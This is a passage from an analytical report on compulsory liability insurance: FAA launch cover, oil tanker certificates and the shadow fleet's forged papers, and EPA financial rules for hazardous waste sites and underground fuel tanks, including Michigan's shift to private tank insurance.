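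The FAA sets cover for each launch even when one licence authorises many. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all its launch licensing now follows Part 450, under which a single licence can authorise several vehicle configurations, mission profiles and sites. Under Part 440, the policy limit still applies separately to each launch, and the FAA must amend its maximum loss calculation when new information warrants it. Claims from one launch therefore don't reduce the cover for the next, whereas payments from a reactor site's policy reduce the cover left for later claims.

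### What the operator must file

An operator must submit evidence of insurance at least 30 days before the licensed activity begins, unless the FAA agrees to another date. The evidence has three parts:

- a statement by one of the operator's officers that the insurance meets the rules and the licence;
- a certificate signed by the insurer, showing that the policy is in effect and giving its amount, terms and exclusions;
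- an opinion from the insurance broker that the policy complies.

Launch companies consider the broker's opinion redundant. In the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), an industry committee recommended abolishing it because the operator and the FAA already have to confirm the cover.

The policy must protect the company that buys it and "additional insureds", who include the operator's customers, contractors and subcontractors, their employees, and the federal government and its contractors and staff. Congress has also extended protection for space flight participants, the rule's term for passengers, until 30 September 2028. In August, Part 440 still gave the old expiry date of September 2025, with an exception for changes made by Congress.

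Several compulsory terms protect victims from disputes between the operator and its insurer. The policy stays in force if the operator goes bankrupt or fails to pay the premium. If one insured party breaks the policy's conditions, the insurer can use the breach only against that party. The insurer must pay from the first dollar of loss, unless the operator has set aside enough money to cover the deductible.

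The cover must also last long enough for damage to appear. For an orbital launch, it continues for at least 30 days after ignition or after the payload separates from the rocket, whichever is later. Nobody can cancel or reduce it before the date in the licence order without giving the FAA 30 days' notice and obtaining its express approval. The approval requirement protects the public better than a notice period alone, because it lets the FAA keep the policy in force.

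An operator can use its own money instead of insurance if it sets aside reserves or places the full amount in escrow. It must file evidence of this 60 days in advance. The FAA prefers insurance, and the industry committee complained that in practice the agency presumes other methods are unacceptable. The committee asked the FAA to list letters of credit, surety bonds and parent guarantees as acceptable, as the hazardous-waste rules do.

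Operators that deposit cash also face uncertainty about withdrawing it after an accident. One licence cited by the committee requires the company to keep enough in its account to cover the estimated damage, but no rule explains how the FAA decides whether the company may withdraw the rest. The committee wanted the FAA to answer withdrawal requests within 30 days. A fast release would cut the cost of using reserves, but the operator would make the first damage estimate and would benefit from a low one.

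### Who pays after an accident

The money for third-party claims comes in three layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one launch |
|---|---|---|
| Required cover | The insurer, or the operator from its reserves | Up to the FAA's figure, at most $500m |
| Government payment | The federal government, if Congress provides the money | The next $1.5bn in 1989 dollars, about $3.1bn in 2017 |
| Remaining claims | The operator or another liable party | Everything above |

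Congress has not guaranteed the second layer. Under 51 U.S.C. 50915, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, the government can pay only to the extent that Congress has appropriated money in advance or passes further legislation. Once a court determination indicates that claims may exceed the required cover, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The statute adjusts the layer for inflation but limits a plan for a single accident to a flat $1.5bn, so victims of a very large accident might need more than one act of Congress.

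The government layer excludes harm caused by the operator's wilful misconduct, and it does not apply to launches under an experimental permit instead of a licence. However, it can cover a claim from the first dollar if the claim falls under a standard policy exclusion and insurance for that risk is not available at reasonable rates, or if the claim arises after the required policy period has ended. Taxpayers may therefore pay for some small losses as well as very large ones.

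Nobody has yet tested this promise. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) found that no third-party claim had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance, in the United States or the other countries it considered. It also noted that China, France and Russia put no limit on their governments' commitments.

The government layer applies to licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028. Those licences keep it after the deadline. Congress moved the deadline from September 2025 in a defence bill, as SpaceNews reported. It was the ninth extension since 1999. Reactor owners have far more certainty because the authority for new indemnity agreements runs to 2065.

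Cross-waivers keep the companies involved in a launch from suing one another. Each agrees to bear its own property damage and its own employees' injuries, whoever was at fault, unless another party committed wilful misconduct. The operator must pass the waiver on to its contractors and customers, who pass it on to theirs. If a faulty valve destroys a satellite, the satellite's owner cannot recover the loss from the launch company or the valve-maker, so it needs its own property insurance. The government joins the waiver, but only for losses above the cover the operator must buy for government property.

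The waivers leave most of the required liability cover for claims by outsiders and spare suppliers the cost of insuring against one another's claims. They also remove a reason for suppliers to be careful, since a supplier does not pay for a satellite that its part destroys. Members of the public can still sue any company at fault, and the operator's policy covers all of those companies.

### The dispute over the calculation

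GAO's 2012 review found that the FAA had used the same method to calculate maximum loss since 1988 and had never asked outside risk modellers to examine it. The FAA called the method reasonable and conservative but agreed that a review might help. In 2016 it replaced its single accident scenario with simulations. According to GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017), contractors had found the old scenario unrealistic and its casualty estimates probably too high. The new method tended to lower insurance requirements.

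The FAA did not update the $3m it counts for each casualty, a figure GAO dates to 1988. GAO warned that the figure is probably too low and leaves the government with more risk than Congress intended. A research institute recommended $5m to $6m in a study for the FAA. The industry committee wanted to keep $3m, although it cited an average of $5.2m for a death in American general aviation. It argued that many casualties are injuries rather than deaths and that other parts of the calculation are already cautious. These errors may partly cancel out, but keeping a figure known to be too low to offset others that may be too high makes the result harder to check.

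GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) criticised the FAA for changing its method without re-examining the probability thresholds, which divide the risk between companies and taxpayers. It also found that the FAA had no guidance on when to use each of its two modelling tools, though one could give misleading results for some launches.

In 1996 the FAA estimated that a launch from a federal site had no more than about a 1 in 1 million chance of injuring a member of the public. If the FAA had used 1 in 1 million as the threshold for third-party losses, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and no operator would have needed liability insurance. The FAA did not believe Congress wanted this, so it chose 1 in 10 million to produce a measurable requirement.

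The industry committee is right that the FAA did not derive this number from actuarial evidence. The committee's proposed threshold of 1 in 1 million would lower premiums by moving losses to the government layer. The FAA told the committee that current launches would probably still need a meaningful amount of cover at that threshold, which answers the agency's original objection. But the FAA's statement also implies that some launches now pose a greater risk to the public than it assumed in 1996, which is a poor reason to require less insurance.

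The committee also relied on the industry's record of about 1,000 American launches since 1986 without an injury to an uninvolved member of the public. That record is evidence that such injuries are not common, but it cannot resolve a dispute over how rare they are. Even if each launch had a 1 in 330 chance of causing one, there would be about a 5% chance of no such injuries in 1,000 launches.

In September 2025 the FAA told GAO that it would begin revising Part 440 in early 2026, including the casualty figure. The old thresholds and ceilings were still in force in August 2026. The changes proposed since then concern other parts of launch licensing:

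- In July the FAA proposed waiving 13 statutes for commercial space licences. The list in Holland & Knight's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) consists mainly of environmental laws and does not include the insurance requirement.
- Five proposals in October would introduce electronic filing and reduce duplicate safety analyses, according to Legal 500's *FAA Proposes 5 Rules To Streamline Part 450 Commercial Space Licensing* (2026).
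- Three more in November cover when an operator must abort a flight and how it assesses uncontrolled reentries. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, expects a larger overhaul in 2027.

Faster licensing will make any error in the maximum loss calculation matter more. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reported that the FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035.

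### What insurers check

Part 440 does not require insurers to inspect a rocket or launch site. The industry committee reported that insurers analyse each licensee and may limit the cover they offer, but in describing the market it mentioned no equivalent of ANI's engineering visits to reactors. It argued that a more open FAA calculation would give insurers greater certainty, which suggests that they rely at least partly on the regulator's work. The limited public evidence suggests that insurers assess risk mainly from documents while the FAA reviews safety.

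Prices also suggest that insurers do not simply adopt the FAA's probabilities. In 2012 GAO put the average requirement at $99m and the premium at about 1% of the cover, or roughly $1m a launch. At the FAA's estimated 1 in 1 million chance of injuring anyone, the insurer would expect to pay less than $100 a launch for casualties. Property claims, legal costs and the capital needed to back a large policy explain some of the difference, and insurers may also doubt the estimate.

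The amount of cover available is also uncertain. Industry representatives told GAO in 2012 that insurers would generally provide up to $500m per launch. The 2024 committee thought that even $300m to $400m would probably be unobtainable if every operator needed it. Both warned that a single large claim could quickly raise prices or reduce the supply.

A safer launch plan may save an operator more by reducing the cover the FAA requires than by lowering the insurer's premium rate. At a premium of 1%, an operator that changed its route and cut its required cover from $198m to $100m would save about $1m on each launch. To plan such a change, the operator needs to know which features of the launch most affect the FAA's figure, but the committee said the FAA had refused it full access to the modelling reports. The committee asked the agency to give each licensee a breakdown of the main factors and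 to train companies to run the calculation themselves.

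## Oil tankers: certificates that ports check

A tanker may load in one country, be registered in a second and spill its oil on the coast of a third. Its owner is often a company whose only asset is the ship, which may have sunk by the time claims are made. Governments therefore require each tanker to carry proof of insurance, and both the country that registers the ship and the countries whose ports it uses have to check that proof.

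Most maritime nations check oil tankers' insurance certificates under the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage, 1992. The United States is not a party and runs its own system under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

### The 1992 Convention

The IOPC Funds, intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims when a shipowner's cover falls short, publish the Convention's text in *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). The Convention makes a tanker's registered owner liable for oil pollution without proof of fault. The owner is exempt if the damage resulted from war or an exceptional natural event, or if the only cause was a third party's sabotage or a government's neglect of navigation aids. Victims generally cannot sue the crew, pilot, charterer or salvors, so claims fall on one insurance policy, as they do after a reactor accident.

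The duty to insure applies to ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of persistent oil, such as crude or heavy fuel oil, in bulk as cargo. The owner obtains a "blue card" from its insurer, confirming that the cover meets the Convention, and submits it to the flag state, the country that registers the ship. The Convention does not mention blue cards, but registries rely on them. Once the flag state has determined that the cover complies, it issues a certificate that lists the ship, the owner, the insurer and the period of validity. The ship carries the certificate, and the registry keeps a copy. A ship from a country outside the Convention can get its certificate from any member state, and a government can certify its own commercial ships without buying insurance.

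A member state must not let a tanker under its flag trade without a certificate. It must also ensure that cover is in force for any ship, wherever registered, that enters or leaves its ports with more than 2,000 tons of oil aboard. The Convention leaves enforcement to national law, which can let officials refuse entry or detain a ship. Even an owner whose flag state is lax therefore needs cover to sell its cargo in most of the world.

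Port officials mainly check the certificate, not the insurer's finances. Each member state of the Convention must treat other members' certificates as equal to its own. If it doubts that the insurer could pay, it can ask to consult the state that issued the certificate, but the Convention gives it no right to reject the certificate on that ground.

An insurer that wants to cancel coverage before the certificate expires must give the registry three months' notice, unless the owner surrenders the certificate or the state issues a new one. Most tanker voyages take less time than that, so the registry should know about a cancellation well before an uninsured ship reaches a port.

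### The American certificate of financial responsibility

American law covers more ships. The September 2026 version of the US Coast Guard's *33 CFR Part 138* applies the duty to nearly all vessels over 300 gross tons that use American waters, whether or not they carry oil as cargo. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, not its weight. A 2010 statute extended the duty to tank vessels over 100 gross tons, according to the Coast Guard's proposal to update its rules.

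The operator must apply at least 21 days before it needs the certificate, and can prove that it can pay in several ways:

- Up to four insurers may sign a guarantee. The Coast Guard approves each of them in advance and reviews them every year.
- Up to four companies may give a financial guarantee, and at least one must be the operator's parent or affiliate.
- The operator may insure itself if its working capital and its net worth each equal the required amount. Only assets in the United States count, but the operator must deduct its liabilities anywhere in the world.
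- The operator may propose another method at least 90 days in advance.

Insurers may split a guarantee by percentage but not into layers. A self-insured operator needs enough money only for the ship with the highest requirement. An owner of thirty similar tankers can therefore rely on the same assets for all of them, which would cover one accident but not two close together.

A guarantor can end its guarantee 30 days after the Coast Guard and the operator receive its notice, which is a third of the Convention's notice period. It remains liable for any spill that began before the guarantee ended. Revoking a ship's certificate takes away its right to trade but does not end the guarantee, so victims remain protected.

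Each certificate is valid for up to three years, and the Coast Guard publishes it on its website. An official can look the ship up there instead of relying on a paper from the captain, which makes forgery much harder.

A ship without valid cover may not use American waters. Customs will not give it the clearance it needs to depart, and the Coast Guard may refuse it entry or detain it. The government can also seize the ship and keep it. Operators face civil penalties, and anyone who lies in an application risks prosecution. The owner of a tanker worth tens of millions of dollars probably fears forfeiture more than any fine.

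### The amount for one tanker

Both systems base the required cover on a ship's tonnage. The Convention sets amounts in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit of account based on a basket of major currencies. A ship of up to 5,000 gross tons needs SDR 4.51m of cover, and each further ton adds SDR 631, up to a ceiling of SDR 89.77m. The American system requires $2,500 per ton for a double-hull tanker of more than 3,000 gross tons, with a minimum of about $21.5m. A separate requirement for hazardous substances adds $300 per ton for a large ship.

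The table applies both formulas to a double-hull tanker of 60,000 gross tons. It assumes that one SDR is worth $1.40.

| Requirement | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 Convention | SDR 4.51m + 55,000 × SDR 631 | SDR 39.2m (about $55m) |
| US, oil | 60,000 × $2,500 | $150m |
| US, hazardous substances | 60,000 × $300 | $18m |
| US, total | | $168m |

If only oil spills, the American guarantor owes at most $150m, because the other $18m is reserved for hazardous substances. The gap between the two systems widens for the largest ships. A tanker of 160,000 gross tons reaches the Convention's ceiling of about $126m but needs $448m of cover in the United States.

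The same sums normally cap the owner's liability. Under the Convention, the owner loses this cap only if it caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result.

Neither formula estimates the likely cost of a spill, whereas the FAA tries to estimate the cost of a rocket accident. Under the Convention, a ship's age, condition and safety record don't affect the amount. The American amount depends partly on the hull. A single-hull tanker of 60,000 tons would need $240m of cover for oil, compared with $150m for a double-hull tanker of the same size. An owner can work out either amount in a minute and cannot lower it by disputing a model, but a careful operator must buy as much cover as a careless one with the same kind of ship.

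The Coast Guard adjusts its limits for inflation, as it did in a December rule (US Coast Guard 2022). The Convention's limits have not changed since November 2003. Governments can raise them without a new treaty, but only to three times the 1992 figures. For the tanker in the table, the maximum would be SDR 78.3m, or about $110m, still below the American amount for oil.

If the owner's cover is not enough, the 1992 Fund can raise total compensation for one spill to as much as SDR 203m. Oil receivers in member states finance the fund, which spreads the cost across an industry, as the reactor owners' pool does. Some states also belong to a supplementary fund that raises the total to SDR 750m.

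### Suing the insurer directly

Marine insurance traditionally reimburses shipowners for what they have already paid to others. If an owner is insolvent and cannot pay first, the insurer may owe nothing. Both systems solve this problem by letting victims sue the insurer directly, a right called direct action.

The insurer also loses most of the defences it could use against its own customer:

| Insurer's defence | 1992 Convention | US rules |
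|---|---|---|
| The claim exceeds the required cover | Allowed | Allowed, unless the guarantor knew or should have known that the ship's tonnage certificate was wrong |
| The owner would not have been liable, for example because of war | Allowed | Allowed where the federal statute gives the owner that defence |
| The owner caused the spill by wilful misconduct | Allowed | Allowed |
| The owner is bankrupt | Barred | Barred |
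| The owner did not pay its premium | Barred | Barred |
| The owner lied to the insurer or broke the policy's terms | Barred | Barred, unless the conduct amounts to wilful misconduct that caused the spill |

If an owner conceals a serious hull defect when buying a policy and the hull later fails, the insurer can normally refuse to pay the owner. Under either system, it must still pay the victims unless it can prove that the owner's wilful misconduct caused the damage. After paying them, it can try to recover the money from the owner, who may be unable to repay it. Because insurers cannot use their policy terms to avoid victims' claims, they have more reason to inspect a ship before covering it.

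An insurer can avoid paying victims if it proves that the owner's wilful misconduct caused the damage, and the worst owners are the most likely to give it grounds for this defence. If the defence succeeds, victims in Convention states can claim compensation from the Fund.

### Why the shipowners' clubs refused to sign

Protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs are mutual insurers that shipowners formed to cover one another's liabilities. The largest belong to the International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members insure most of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs already issued blue cards under the international convention, so the American government might have expected them to sign its guarantees too.

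The clubs were willing to insure pollution in American waters but refused to become guarantors whom anyone could sue in American courts. The Oil Pollution Act let states impose their own unlimited liability on top of federal law. The clubs feared that a court might hold a guarantor to more than the guaranteed amount, or make a club pay once under the guarantee and again under the owner's policy. They also did not want to lose their policy defences.

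Part 138 now addresses some of these concerns. By signing, a guarantor does not automatically consent to unlimited liability or to direct action under any other law. If a court finds the guarantor liable for more than the guaranteed amount, the guarantee is void for the excess.

The government went ahead without the clubs and published the US Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994) on 1 July that year. The insurance requirement began to apply to tankers at the end of the year. Shipping companies had warned that tankers might be unable to call at American ports, but specialist guarantors, including Shoreline and the Shipowners Insurance and Guaranty Company (SIGCo), entered the market in time. They charged owners a fee to sign the guarantee, while the clubs continued to insure the underlying liability.

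A specialist guarantor can therefore expect the owner's club to bear most of the cost of an ordinary spill. The guarantor's main exposure is to claims that it must pay but the club can refuse, for instance because the owner broke the club's rules. The arrangement kept the ports open, but it made owners pay for a second contract because their main insurers objected to letting claimants sue them directly.

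### How the clubs monitor members

A careless member costs the rest of the club money, as at NEIL, the reactor owners' mutual. A club normally accepts a ship only if an approved classification society, a private body that sets and checks technical standards, has certified the ship's condition. The club may also send its own surveyor, particularly to an older ship. If the surveyor finds defects, the club can set a deadline for repairs, exclude claims arising from them, or end the cover.

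A member can also lose cover by letting its ship fall out of class or by trading in breach of sanctions. A tanker cannot renew its certificate without a blue card, so the club's decision can keep it out of most major ports.

The clubs in the International Group also insure one another. Each pays claims up to a fixed amount, shares larger claims with the others, and joins them in buying reinsurance for the largest. Every club loses money if another admits badly run ships. But the club that admits such a ship keeps the whole premium and shares any large losses, so the Group needs common rules to stop members from competing by lowering their standards.

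### Spills since 1990

Large oil spills from tankers (more than 700 tonnes) fell from an average of about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s and 2 in the 2010s. These figures come from ITOPF, a spill-response organisation funded by shipowners and their insurers.

The timing makes it hard to credit compulsory insurance with the fall in oil spills. The biggest fall came before the Oil Pollution Act and the 1992 Convention. An earlier convention, adopted in 1969 and in force from 1975, already required tankers to carry insurance. It may have contributed to that fall, but so may the safety and pollution rules that governments introduced in the same period.

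The later fall is just as hard to explain. The Oil Pollution Act increased owners' liability, required more cover and began phasing out single-hull tankers at the same time. Over the following two decades, other countries adopted their own double-hull rules, while port inspections and navigation equipment improved. The American insurance formula also depends on hull type, so replacing a single-hull ship reduced both an owner's spill risk and its required cover.

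A double hull can directly prevent a spill in a low-energy grounding or collision, because the outer hull can tear without opening a cargo tank. Insurance can prevent spills only by influencing an owner's decisions, so its effect is harder to detect. To measure it, researchers would need to compare similar ships, with similar hulls and routes, whose insurers differed in how closely they inspected them.

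There is better evidence that the system compensates victims. By 2025 the IOPC Funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1bn, on top of what owners and their insurers paid.

### Forged and doubtful certificates, 2022 to 2026

The certificate system works best when shipowners need access to ports that check certificates and cover from insurers that governments trust, but since 2022 a large group of tankers has operated without either. In December 2022, Western governments barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude that sold above a capped price, at first $60 a barrel. Russia turned to what the Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* calls shadow vessels. These ships are disproportionately old and typically lack cover from the International Group. Their ownership is hidden, and often their movements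 are too. The shipbroker BRS estimated in August 2025 that there were 1,140 shadow oil tankers, more than 18% of the world's oil tanker fleet.

A tanker without International Group cover may still be insured. Some have policies from Russian or other insurers whose ability to pay claims is hard for outsiders to judge. Others carry documents from companies that are not authorized to sell insurance or do not exist.

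Ro Marine is the largest documented case of false insurance certificates. It presented itself as an Oslo insurer and issued certificates to 255 ships, 76 of which investigators have linked to the shadow fleet, according to The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026). Norway charged its owner and managers in 2025 with forgery and running an illegal insurance business. A registry that accepted one of these documents without checking the company could have issued a genuine state certificate for cover that did not exist.

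A second case involves Seaguard P&I, supposedly a German insurer. РБК-Україна's *Тіньовий флот РФ возить нафту за фальшивими страховками*, a Ukrainian news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says that the sanctioned tanker Paz and at least four other ships held Seaguard certificates. No such company exists in Germany, and its address in Pinneberg is a block of flats. The documents came from Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which has an interest in exposing Russian shipping, but anyone can check whether the company is registered and what is at its address.

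Some ships also have false registrations. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, had identified 587 vessels flying false flags by late November 2026, up from 529 in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Fraudsters build websites for sham registries, and some ships claim to be registered in countries that have no international registry. This undermines the Convention's first step, since no real flag state has checked these ships' insurance. In guidelines adopted in April, the IMO asked registries to examine applicants and owners more carefully.

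A forged certificate is most useful to a tanker that passes a country's coast without calling at its ports, because the Convention's port check applies when a ship enters or leaves a port or offshore terminal. A tanker can load in Russia, sail through the Baltic and the English Channel, and unload in Asia without stopping in the countries most exposed to a spill, so those countries can't use the port check.

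Those countries began by asking passing tankers, by radio or other means, to disclose their insurance. They still do so through the Shadow Fleet Expert Group, a Nordic-Baltic initiative that first met in 2024 and has grown to fourteen countries. Officials log any ship that refuses or gives false details and share the logs with one another. This information has contributed to the European Union's sanctions list, which named 632 shadow-fleet vessels by 23 April 2026. A listed ship loses access to European ports, insurance, finance and tugs.

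These penalties affect owners that still want European services, but do little to tankers that already operate without them. They also push those tankers further from the insurers most likely to inspect them. Sanctions can therefore conflict with insurance requirements. Excluding a ship from reputable cover may reduce Russia's income but leave coastal states with a worse-insured ship offshore.

Governments have since begun boarding ships. International law lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. Doubtful insurance alone is not enough, so officials focus on the flag. France seized the tanker Deyna in March 2026, and Royal Marines boarded a 244-metre tanker in the English Channel on 14 June (Morgan, 2026, *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement*). On 1 December an EU naval force boarded the sanctioned tanker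 Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless.

The Maritime Executive reported that the research group CREA found Europe's crackdown on false flags was getting results. Part of the change may come from owners switching to the Russian flag, which navies are reluctant to challenge. The shipping-data company Windward counted 69 tankers that did so in about eight months, including the Phoenix, which had claimed to be registered in Benin. Russia offers these ships state-backed insurance and sometimes a naval escort. Estonia has ruled out using force to detain tankers in the Baltic because of the risk of a clash with Russia.

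A Russian-flagged tanker can carry a genuine certificate, and other members of the 1992 Convention have to accept it because Russia is also a member. It is unclear whether the insurer would pay foreign victims after a major spill, and whether sanctions would block the payment. Coastal states can ask Russia for a consultation about the insurer, but this is a weak remedy in these circumstances.

Even reliable insurance would not cover some dangers. In December 2024 the tanker Eagle S struck five undersea cables in the Gulf of Finland. The Convention covers only damage from oil contamination, so a certificate would not have helped the cables' owners. Someone also attached a limpet mine to the Phoenix. If a court classed such an attack as an act of war, neither the owner nor its insurer would be liable for the resulting spill.

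After an ordinary accident, the 1992 Fund would still compensate victims in its member states. If the 60,000-ton tanker in the earlier example spilled its cargo and its certificate proved worthless, the Fund could pay up to SDR 203m. Companies that receive oil in member states would then have to cover the SDR 39.2m that the insurer should have paid, even if they had never bought oil from that ship.

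## Hazardous waste sites and fuel tanks: notice before cover ends

A tanker's insurer must warn the ship's registry three months before cancelling cover. The insurer of an underground fuel tank in the United States has to give only 60 days' notice, or 10 if the owner has not paid the premium, and sends it only to the owner. The regulator may therefore not learn of the cancellation until the petrol station is already uninsured.

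Hazardous waste sites and fuel tanks both fall under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, but the EPA wrote separate financial rules for them. A waste site has its own permit, and its operator files proof of cover with the regulator. There are far more tank owners, and many are small businesses, so they keep most of the paperwork themselves.

### Three duties at a waste site

A waste site's operator must show that it can pay to close the site, look after it afterwards, and compensate outsiders harmed by an accident. EPA's model permit puts each duty in a separate condition, and the amounts are cumulative. The accident amounts below come from *Liability requirements* in the July 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations.

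| Duty | What the money is for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Shutting the site safely | The latest cost estimate |
| Care after closure, mainly at disposal sites | Monitoring and maintenance, normally for 30 years | The latest cost estimate |
| Sudden accidents | Outsiders' claims, for example after an explosion | $1m per accident, $2m a year |
| Gradual accidents, at landfills, waste ponds and similar sites | Outsiders' claims, for example after years of seepage | $3m per accident, $6m a year |

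The first two duties resemble the clean-up bonds that mines post, while the accident duties are ordinary liability cover. An operator that combines both kinds of accident cover needs at least $4m per accident and $8m a year. To meet this requirement from its own finances, it needs working capital and tangible net worth of at least $48m each, six times the yearly amount. A company with an investment-grade bond rating needs only the net worth.

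The regulator may raise or lower the required accident cover to match the risk at a particular site. Otherwise, unlike closure estimates, the amounts do not rise with inflation, so they buy less each year. EPA put the accident rule into effect in July 1982, and the 2004 edition of the Code already required the same $1m and $2m for sudden accidents.

The insurer's endorsement or certificate must match EPA's wording exactly, and the operator sends the regulator a signed duplicate. The regulator can also ask for the policy itself. The insurer needs only a licence, or eligibility to sell specialist cover, in one state. If a claim uses up part of the cover, the operator must report this within 30 days.

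EPA's 1982 wording also kept accident cover in force until 60 days after the regulator received written notice of cancellation. An insurer could cancel closure insurance only for unpaid premiums, and only after giving both the operator and the regulator 120 days' notice. Even then, the policy stayed in force if the regulator ordered closure or the operator entered bankruptcy before the notice period ended, so the insurer could not withdraw just as the closure money was about to be needed.

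### A tank owner's cancellation letter, day by day

The federal tank rules, in Part 280 of the same Code, require petrol stations and other busy sites to have $1m of cover for each leak. Owners who don't sell fuel and handle no more than 10,000 gallons a month need $500,000. Yearly cover must total $1m for up to 100 tanks and $2m for more. The cover must pay for cleanup and neighbours' claims.

An owner certifies its cover when it registers a new tank, then keeps the policy and a signed certification at the site or its office. It sends evidence of cover to the regulator if a tank leaks, if it cannot replace lost cover, or if the regulator asks.

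Suppose an owner signs for a cancellation letter on 1 September 2026. What follows depends on who sent it and why.

| Day | Insurer leaves for an ordinary reason | Insurer cancels for non-payment or misrepresentation | Surety, guarantor or bank withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (11 September) | Cover continues | Cover may end | Cover continues |
| 60 (31 October) | Cover may end; replacement due | Replacement due | Cover continues; replacement due |
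| After 60 | Owner without a replacement must tell the regulator | Same | Same |
| 120 (30 December) | – | – | Cover may end |
| Six months after cover ends | Last reports under a claims-made policy (30 April 2027) | Last reports under a claims-made policy (11 March 2027) | – |

An owner who finds no replacement must give the regulator the old provider's name and address, the date the cover ends, and the old policy or bond. The rules set no separate deadline for this report.

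The gap in cover can be longest when the owner has not paid the premiums. Cover can end on day 10, but the owner has until day 60 to replace it, so a tank can be uninsured for 50 days before the owner has to tell the regulator. Such an owner is also more likely than most to lack the money for a clean-up.

The longer notice from sureties, guarantors and banks gives the regulator 60 days to act before the cover ends. If the owner has no replacement by day 60 and the regulator knows of or suspects a leak, the regulator can make the provider pay money into a trust. It cannot make an insurer do this. The regulator depends on the owner to report the problem promptly, because the provider notifies only the owner. Road hauliers' insurers, by contrast, must also notify the federal regulator.

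Different deadlines apply if an insurer or bank goes bankrupt or loses its authority to provide the cover. A tank owner then has 30 days after learning of it to find another provider, while a waste site's operator has 60 days from the event.

Unlike landfills in 1985, a fuel tank without financial cover does not automatically lose its right to operate. Its owner and operator are both liable for the lack of cover, even though only one of them had to obtain it. Under a 2005 federal law, nobody may deliver fuel to a tank the regulator has declared ineligible, and some states use this ban against tanks without cover. An owner can end the duty to maintain cover by permanently closing the tank, but if the tank has leaked, the duty lasts until the clean-up is complete.

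If no insurer will sell the cover, the tank statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, lets EPA suspend enforcement for a class of tanks or a whole state. EPA can renew a suspension if owners have made substantial progress towards forming a risk retention group, an insurer owned by businesses that face similar risks. It can also renew one if forming such a group is impossible and the state cannot or will not set up a fund. T & S Brass, the company with the uninsured waste pond, had no comparable relief.

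### Leaks found after the policy ends

Sixty days' notice gives an owner time to find a new policy, but it does not ensure that anyone will pay for a leak that has already begun. Most serious leaks come from corrosion, which develops over years and out of sight.

A claims-made tank policy covers only leaks that began after an agreed "retroactive date". EPA requires the policy to keep accepting claims for six months after cancellation or non-renewal. This extended reporting period covers only leaks that began before the policy ended, and it does not apply if the new policy has the same or an earlier retroactive date.

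Suppose the old policy had a retroactive date of 1 January 2020 and ended on 31 October 2026. A leak began in August 2026.

| Owner finds and reports the leak in | New policy covers leaks since January 2020 | New policy covers leaks since 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | New insurer pays | Old insurer pays |
| June 2027 | New insurer pays | Nobody pays |

The owner has continuous cover of $1m in both columns. A regulator who looked only at the certificate might not see the difference, because EPA's standard certificate has spaces for the policy period and the limits but none for the retroactive date.

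Insurers can also dispute when a leak began. Detectors often cannot show which of several neighbouring tanks is leaking, let alone when the first fuel escaped. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, observe that lawsuits over tank leaks depend on testimony from competing experts in geology, engineering and epidemiology. A soil test when the owner changes insurers would help with such disputes by recording what was already in the ground, whereas a longer notice period would not settle them.

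Old contamination may also discourage owners from replacing bad tanks. State regulators require a leak inspection when an owner removes a tank, so an owner who suspects an old, uninsured leak has a reason to leave the tank in place. Boyd and Kunreuther, in *Retroactive Liability and Future Risk*, analyse insurance requirements separately for owners with and without liability for past pollution.

### Michigan's move to private insurance

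EPA's 1988 tank rules alarmed owners of small petrol stations, because private insurance was scarce and expensive. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each responded by setting up a state fund that paid for clean-ups and third parties' claims. In a typical state fund, owners paid about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon raised most of the money.

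By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan would have needed another $234m to do the same, and its legislature closed the fund to new claims instead. From 1 July 1995 tank owners in Michigan had to buy private insurance. Insurance arrangements for owners in Illinois and Indiana did not change.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004 one large insurer's basic yearly premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A previous leak added 10% to 20% to the premium. In 1997 two insurers quoted $3,800 and $5,610 to cover a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975 and no corrosion protection, and a third refused to cover it.

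These prices could affect when an owner replaced its tanks. Yin and colleagues calculated that a station with three 25-year-old tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early. Moving a $100,000 project up by a year would cost about $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner would bear the same cost and save nothing on its fee.

The researchers used state records of about 236,000 tanks, including closed ones. They compared the change in Michigan's leak rate between 1990–94 and 1996–2003 with the change in the other two states, leaving out 1995 because the policy changed mid-year. This method, called difference in differences, removes influences that affected all three states equally, such as the federal deadline of December 1998 for protecting old tanks from corrosion. State funds were so cheap that almost every owner used one where it could, which also helped the comparison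 because careful owners had not already chosen private insurance.

| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall | Fall in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 | 46% |
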